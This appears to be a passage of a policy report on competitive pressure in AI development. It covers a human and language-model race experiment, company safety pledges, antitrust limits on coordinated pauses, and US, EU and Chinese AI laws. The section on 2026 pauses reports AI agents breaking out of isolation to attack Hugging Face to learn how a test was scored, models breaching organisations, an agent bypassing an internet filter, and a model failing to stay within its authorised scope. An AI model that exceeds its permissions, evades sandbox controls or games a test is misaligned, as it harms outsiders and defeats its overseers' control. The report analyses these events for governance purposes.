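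Companies can cooperate in this sense by agreeing on a minimum level of testing while still competing on price, speed and quality.

### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a test of how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing against one other person.

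In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

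These rules reward cutting a few corners even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90%. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and your opponent always plays Safe. If you do the same, you split the prize and earn 59 units. If you play Unsafe every round, you expect about 12. A single Unsafe move wins you the whole prize but carries a 10% chance of a setback, so you expect about 99, but your opponent can make the same calculation.

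Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round on, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. A third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

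After seeing these results, the researchers devised exploratory analyses. In one, the odds of an Unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe, which fits the idea that recklessness spreads through retaliation or self-defence. But in another, which gave each pair its own baseline, the link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

The claim in the paper's title has less support. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. This pattern was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the estimate has the opposite sign in the simpler regressions. Part of the difficulty is that Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the effect of a player's position is hard to separate from the habits that produced it.

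The experiment also can't show that rivalry itself makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group of people who developed the technology alone, with the same payoffs and risks.

### Language models in the same race

In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 sequences of moves from each of seven language models playing this game with the 340 human sequences. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, and humans 56%.

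The models also differed in how much they responded to risk. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and about half the time when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk. An algorithm that grouped similar sequences of play found eleven patterns. Humans showed all eleven, but most of the models kept to a few.

Pham and colleagues then added a description of the company's executive to the prompt. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The risk-seeking label acted much like an instruction, so the results give little evidence of whether the models have a stable attitude to risk.

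It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models may well have done better.

In another 180 races with three, four or five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Armstrong and colleagues' full-information model would suggest a steady rise with more rivals, but neither GPT model showed one. The payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so these figures are weak evidence either way.

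### What the games leave out

Han co-wrote the imitation model and both studies of play, so these are not independent tests of the idea. They also share assumptions that may not hold for companies. The players know that cutting safety makes them exactly 50% faster and how likely a setback is, while a developer knows neither. A developer may skip a test because it thinks the danger is negligible, and better evidence could then change its behaviour even if competition stayed the same.

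Companies also make decisions through boards, managers and engineers who may disagree, and they worry about lawsuits, regulators and their reputations. Participants playing for a few pounds had none of these concerns. A setback in the human experiment hurt only the player who had it, whereas the worst AI accidents would hurt other people. This difference probably makes the experiment understate how much risk companies would take, since people have less reason to avoid a risk that others bear.

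The models can therefore show that careful people may end up in a reckless race, and show which changes to the incentives would help. They don't measure how much safety any particular company has given up, which we can only learn from the company's own conduct.

### Whether safety can win customers

The main objection to all these models is that they treat safety only as a competitive disadvantage. Askell and colleagues describe ordinary product markets, where customers pay more for safer products and avoid companies with a bad safety record. Competition could then make products safer. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on a similar mechanism, except that recruits, rather than customers, favor safer companies.

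The first payoff table shows what a real race to the top would take. Suppose that when only one company cuts safety, *t* units of business move from it to its careful rival. The careful company then gets *t* instead of 0, and the other gets 4 − *t* instead of 4. If *t* is greater than 1, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither company needs to trust the other. But if customers notice only half of the corner-cutting, *t* has to be greater than 2.

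So the objection depends on what customers can see and what they care about. They notice when a model invents facts or leaks their data, and they may leave because of it. But they can hardly judge whether a developer properly tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. They also might not pay for such tests, since most of the victims would be other people. Askell and colleagues make the same point about cars, where faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so the risk of causing damage worth many times its assets deters it no more than the risk of causing just enough to bankrupt it.

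Rivalry could make AI products more reliable while doing little about the gravest risks, or even making them worse. Evidence that customers reward a developer's reputation for safety would support the idea of a race to the top only if it concerned precautions that protect outsiders from harm and that outsiders could check.

Another objection is that being first may not be worth much. Askell and colleagues admit their argument assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they cite research suggesting that companies that enter a market later often do better because they can learn from the pioneer. If that is true of AI, a company loses little by waiting for its tests to finish. Companies would then have less reason to race, though they might still hurry if investors and staff believed speed was decisive.

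Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't all keep cutting safety to get there first. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together make safety failures expensive for the companies responsible. If so, industries in which safety is profitable are poor evidence that it would be profitable without the law.

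## What companies can do by promises and agreements

Without a law that penalizes carelessness, safety depends on what each company promises and what the companies can agree among themselves. A company's safety team usually only advises. It can test a model, report what it finds and recommend a delay, but executives decide whether to release the model, and they can overrule or replace anyone who objects. Even if the team has a formal veto, the executives or the board can take it away. No team has authority over another company's models, either. A researcher at Anthropic who discovers a dangerous capability may be able to hold back the next Claude, but can't stop Google or DeepSeek from building a model with the same capability.

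### What holds a company to its own framework

A company's board can order executives to follow the safety framework and dismiss them if they don't, but in practice it needs the support of staff and investors. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave. Within a week he had returned and most of the directors who removed him had left the board. The board had accused him of a lack of candour, not of breaking safety rules, but a board that dismissed an executive over safety could face the same revolt.

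OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors are legally required to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors who neglect this duty, but members of the public can't.

Companies can make bolder promises in their charters. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. But as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the charter doesn't define such a project or specify how close it must be. It gives only an example of what might trigger the promise, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would therefore judge for itself whether a rival qualified.

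A contract gives someone outside the company the right to enforce its promise. For instance, a large customer could require a developer to test each model before release, and sue if it didn't. However, the two parties can agree to drop the requirement, and most of the people a dangerous model would harm are not parties to the contract.

Consumer law applies whether or not there is a contract. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices, so a company that advertised tests it had never run could face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The offence would be the false claim, not the failure to test. A company can stay within the law by promising less, or by revising its framework before departing from it. Customers, staff and investors may still punish a company for weakening a promise, but only if they notice and care.

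### Revisions and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a central promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that promise, and Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This change is what one would expect from a developer in a close race, and it makes a pause under the policy unlikely while the top models are nearly tied.

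That summer, both companies paused some of their work anyway. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, such as writing and running programs) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

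OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused its latest models' deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

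Other developers released models in the same month. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash on 21 August, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026). But OpenAI began rolling out its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run.

OpenAI paused again later in September after an agent in training slipped past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It gave no date for resuming training, saying only that it first had to be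 confident it had additional safeguards.

At the end of the month, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access.

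The dates show that a developer will sometimes stop valuable work while its rivals carry on, but not that the pauses led to the rivals' releases or caused OpenAI to lose customers. The pauses followed failures, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. Two weeks is a short time, though it matters more in an industry where the record-holding model typically leads for about seven weeks. The shelved release is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model.

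### Attempts to move together

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that none could be confident the others would follow.

Companies have cooperated more readily on narrower projects. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which funds safety research and runs a voluntary scheme for sharing information. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models already public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have worked together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be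 AI giant* (2026). That project protects the companies' own business, so it is little evidence of whether they would cooperate when doing so hurt their business.

In 2026 the companies began to discuss the pace of development itself. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July brought together senior people from rival companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's essay of 12 September went further by proposing three steps: independent evaluators embedded in each company, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The six company heads signed their accord with Trump on 29 September.

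| Initiative | Who signed or pledged | What they promised | If they break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | More than 1,200 employees and executives | Nothing about their own companies' conduct; they asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing down | There is nothing to break |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic | To embed independent evaluators | Loss of reputation; possible FTC action if it misled consumers |
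| Altman's reply, 12 September | OpenAI | To match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators | The same |
| White House accord, 29 September | Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia), with Trump | Internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee | No legal penalty |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It covers all the leading American developers but none of the Chinese ones. *China Daily* had already objected to Amodei's plan, saying a global safety framework without China was "not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

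Companies can fairly easily match a pledge about evaluators or auditors, because an evaluator delays a model only if someone has to act on the findings. It is much harder to commit to waiting when a rival might not. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such an offer could work in an assurance game, where each company would be careful if it were sure the others would be. But it remains only an expectation until enough rivals make the same offer and someone can check that they have stopped.

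Zuckerberg doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. On 15 September he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement. Anthropic, quoted by Felstead, answers that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world time to decide what to do. Both claims can be true, because a delay can make one company's model safer but can't slow progress at the frontier if other companies are nearly level.

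### Why the companies can't simply sign a pact

The companies could try to turn these offers into a contract with penalties for breaking it, but in the United States this might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output. A pact to stop training or delay a release looks much like the last of these.

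The legal risk depends on the scheme's design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers are told of the failure and pause work on similar models, and they all resume only when they reach set safety thresholds. If each developer decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement and so little legal risk. If they sign a contract to pause, a court may well treat it as illegal *per se*. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

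The table sets out the risks of different kinds of joint action, drawing on Felstead's analysis and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| Joint action | Legal risk in the US | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing software vulnerabilities, signs of attack and defensive techniques | Low | The information is technical and reveals little about prices or plans |
| Running common tests or writing open safety standards | Usually manageable | Courts can apply the rule of reason, but a standard could be used to shut out rivals |
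| Using a shared auditor whose findings make several developers pause | High, but arguable | One developer's result limits another's output |
| Discussing release dates, training budgets or unreleased capabilities | High | These are central to how the companies compete |
| Agreeing to pause training or delay products | Very high | It may count as limiting output, which is normally illegal *per se* |
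| Agreeing on minimum prices to pay for safety work | Very high | Price fixing is illegal *per se*, whatever its purpose |

An agreement between companies to limit competition may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so a court will not readily accept that an industry is too dangerous for competition.

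Developers could reply that an AI pause would respond directly to a failed safety test, whereas the engineers banned a way of setting prices and hoped that safety would follow. Courts also sometimes decline to condemn an agreement outright if they have little experience of its type, and Felstead thinks they might be more lenient because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to show a benefit to competition. They could argue that buyers get a more reliable product, but it is less clear that protecting people who never buy it would count.

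On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this will make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say that the agreement largely took shape on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's essay, and they cite the July letter as evidence of earlier coordination. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

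The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. Public praise for an essay isn't obviously a contract or a conspiracy, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. But a company's lawyers must also consider the cost of years in court and the risk of paying triple damages if the company loses. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that would make a pause effective would also prove that the companies had made an agreement. Vague promises are safer in court, but rivals have little reason to trust them.

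An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it mentions limits on production and technical development as examples. An agreement can escape the ban if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
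- Every restriction in it is indispensable.
- It doesn't eliminate competition.

A pause would have difficulty with the first condition, unless the companies could show that safer development counts as progress.

EU law is more permissive toward joint research. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many research agreements, but agreements between competitors qualify only if the companies' combined market share is no more than 25%, and the largest AI developers might exceed that. Constantin says that in Europe companies have nobody to ask for a waiver like the one Amodei wants. They must generally judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, although the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. Companies that judge wrongly can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

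### Waivers and guidance

Amodei has asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Some senators had tried to put an antitrust exemption for AI into a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The difference in scope matters because a waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover an agreement to act on them.

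Competition officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing. Two days later, the EU's top antitrust enforcer argued that competition itself reduces the risks of AI (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

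Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice, was more open to discussion. He said the government was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity, according to *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026). Under the existing guidance, from 2014, companies can normally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that Woodward offered to meet any developer with a concern, but said none had yet asked.

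Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the same division, thinks an exemption is unnecessary because the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Altman has also said OpenAI does not need to wait for one. Chris Lehane, the company's chief lobbyist, said in September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption.

Smaller companies have reason to fear an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One noted that industries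 have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Guidance could be a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge the company's plan. A letter would be quicker than a statute and easier to correct, but it limits only the agency that issues it. Courts may find it persuasive, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia have said they oppose exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. Agencies can also withdraw guidance. In December 2024 the two federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, and by February 2026 they had only asked the public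 what should replace them.

Much of this dispute is about different kinds of cooperation. Officials who say the law already allows safety work are probably right about common tests and sharing information on threats. But their assurances do not cover agreements to delay products, for which companies would most need legal protection and officials have the best reason to refuse it. A waiver broad enough to permit a real slowdown could also permit a cartel, unless someone outside the companies set the conditions and checked that the companies met them.

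### The case for acting anyway

Voluntary action is fast. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators within a day, and it announced its first pause about five weeks after the Hugging Face breach. By contrast, AP reported that members of Congress still had no clear consensus in early December on which ideas to put into a law. If dangerous capabilities appear faster than governments can legislate, company promises may be the only protection at first.

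Promises and agreements let companies try out practices before lawmakers make them compulsory. Some state laws already draw on company frameworks. Nobody yet knows exactly how much access an evaluator embedded in a company needs, or how to protect trade secrets without hiding dangers. If several developers try different arrangements, lawmakers can copy the one that works. A statute written before those trials might require the wrong thing, and it would be harder to revise than a company policy.

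But the same flexibility allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. Voluntary promises are therefore most useful for measures that companies will still want to keep as competition increases, such as sharing information about attacks, testing one another's models and giving evaluators access. They are least dependable when a developer has to hold back a valuable model while its rivals go ahead.

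A statute could require every developer in a country to stop at the same threshold. As Felstead points out, this would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. The EU has already made some precautions compulsory. Asked in September about the proposed slowdown, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that complying with EU rules was a legal duty, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*.

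## How a safety finding becomes a legal duty

Turning a safety practice into law takes seven steps. Someone finds a danger, and someone devises a repeatable test for it. Lawmakers choose the threshold at which a rule applies and the duty it imposes. They also need a supervisor with access to the evidence, a penalty for developers that ignore the duty, and a way to revise the rule as models change. If any step fails, the public can be left no safer than before.

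### What can go wrong at each step

If a new model can break into company networks by itself, the developer's staff will probably find out first. They may have reasons to keep quiet, so the law has to get the finding reported. California's SB 53 lets companies and the public report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who disclose serious risks, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

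The finding then has to become a test that produces much the same result whoever runs it. Suppose a regulator bars any model that succeeds in at least half of a set of simulated attacks. A model with a true success rate of 55% would score below half on a set of 50 attacks about 20% of the time, by luck. If the developer could run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the model would pass about 48% of the time. With 500 attacks, the chance of a lucky pass in a single run falls to about 1%, but skilled people have to build all those simulations. The score also depends on the tools and time the tester gives the model, so if the rule doesn't specify these, developers benefit from testing badly.

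Most laws use a threshold to determine which models to examine. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a leading bill in the US House of Representatives, both set theirs at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 fell below that line, so neither text would treat it as a frontier model. Thresholds for harm are just as hard to justify, because no measurement can settle which number is right. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lowered the casualty threshold to 50.

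A legal duty can be too vague or too exact. A developer required to take "reasonable steps" can spend years in court disputing what is reasonable, while one required to run a named test can run it and ignore any danger the test doesn't measure.

Supervisors need access to models and internal records, and enough money to examine them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on California Sen. Jerry McNerney's website. METR also used a model from the same family as the attackers. An investigator that relies on a company's help may have to stop if the company withdraws it, though this reliance doesn't mean METR's findings were wrong.

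Penalties fail when they are smaller than the gain from breaking the rule. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to the legislative summary site PolicyRisk. A House bill on kill switches would allow fines of $20 million for each day a company defies a shutdown order, or $600 million over 30 days. The order might cost the company more than the fines, because it would take away the prize for winning the race, which made small fines useless in Han and colleagues' model.

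Finally, somebody has to keep the rule up to date. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, but the legislature must still pass them. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds by rule but not lower them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This could spare small developers as training runs grow, but it would not cover a developer that reaches a dangerous capability with less compute.

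### The laws already passed

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Supervisor | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | The Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: August 2025. Commission's enforcement powers: August 2026 |
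| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish reports on new models, report critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services for reports; Attorney General for penalties | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | None; developers may volunteer | Outside verifiers must meet state requirements | Government Operations Agency | None for developers that stay out | The state must certify verifiers by January 2028 |
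| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General for penalties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Control harmful content; assess security and register algorithms if the service could sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Set by other laws on cybersecurity and data | August 2023 |

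Illinois has passed a similar transparency law, SB 315, which Trahan's office groups with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

SB 53 makes a company's own framework legally binding. A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the official digest of the bill on CalMatters. Because the developer must implement its framework, departing from it breaks the law, even though the state never wrote or approved the framework. The law also forbids the company to misstate whether it is complying. But the company can change the framework, including by dropping a commitment, as long as it publishes any material change, with a short reason, within 30 days.

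All frontier developers in California, whatever their revenue, must publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include their catastrophic risk assessment results and describe the role of any outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where developers make similar disclosures directly to regulators. A regulator can see trade secrets that a company would remove from a public report, but outside researchers can check only what the company publishes.

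The EU's AI Act goes further in principle, because it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. In practice it also relies on company frameworks. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, to help developers comply. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework, decides which risks are acceptable and justifies its decision to the AI Office. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. Unlike California, the Commission can reject a company's reasoning. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, require developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines.

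China comes closest to setting numerical safety levels, but they apply to the content of models' answers. A 2024 technical document from its cybersecurity standards committee asks providers to test samples of those answers. At least 90% must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The tests cover matters such as forbidden political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass them all and still be able to plan a cyberattack.

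California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, might eventually lead to safety levels in the United States. It sets up a voluntary system in which the state certifies independent organisations to assess AI models, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. Neither the certified organisations nor the registry can stop a developer from releasing a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

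These laws have little enforcement history to judge them by. By early December 2026, SB 53 had applied for eleven months, the Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for four, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. The US government had already shown that it could stop a model without a law on frontier AI. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A statute would limit that power, for example by specifying what evidence officials need and giving the developer a right to appeal.

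### The bills in Congress

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with four other members of the House. It would place developers in three tiers:

- Every developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit.
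- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier and give it unredacted records whenever it asked.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill, says the top tier covers roughly five companies. It also welcomes the lack of a revenue test in the lowest tier. An earlier draft of the bill had exempted well-funded laboratories that had nothing to sell yet.

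The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a safety level of a kind, but two competent verifiers could easily disagree, because they would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

Trahan has been reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. She released a summary on 19 November but no bill text.

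The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals with emergencies. It would require large developers to keep the ability to stop their systems and cut off users, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, at American cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, a later model of the same size could fall below the threshold, but the bill would require the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to update the definition every year.

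Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The draft would also let the government block the release of unsafe models (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it.

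Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would let developers pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

These proposals differ greatly in how easily officials could stop a model.

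| Proposal | What would justify an order | Who could stop the model | Protection for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident that has already happened | DHS | It can appeal, but a petition to DHS does not suspend the order |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary | A fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order; orders expire after 45 or 90 days |
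| Senate draft | A finding that the model is unsafe, on terms still under negotiation | The US government | A challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge has to agree first |

The Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after harm or a loss of control, whereas the other three would let them act on a prediction. Predictions are easier to get wrong, which is a good reason for the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates. Anthropic's requirement for a judge's approval gives developers the most protection, but it could delay action by hours or days when an AI system is already attacking other computers.

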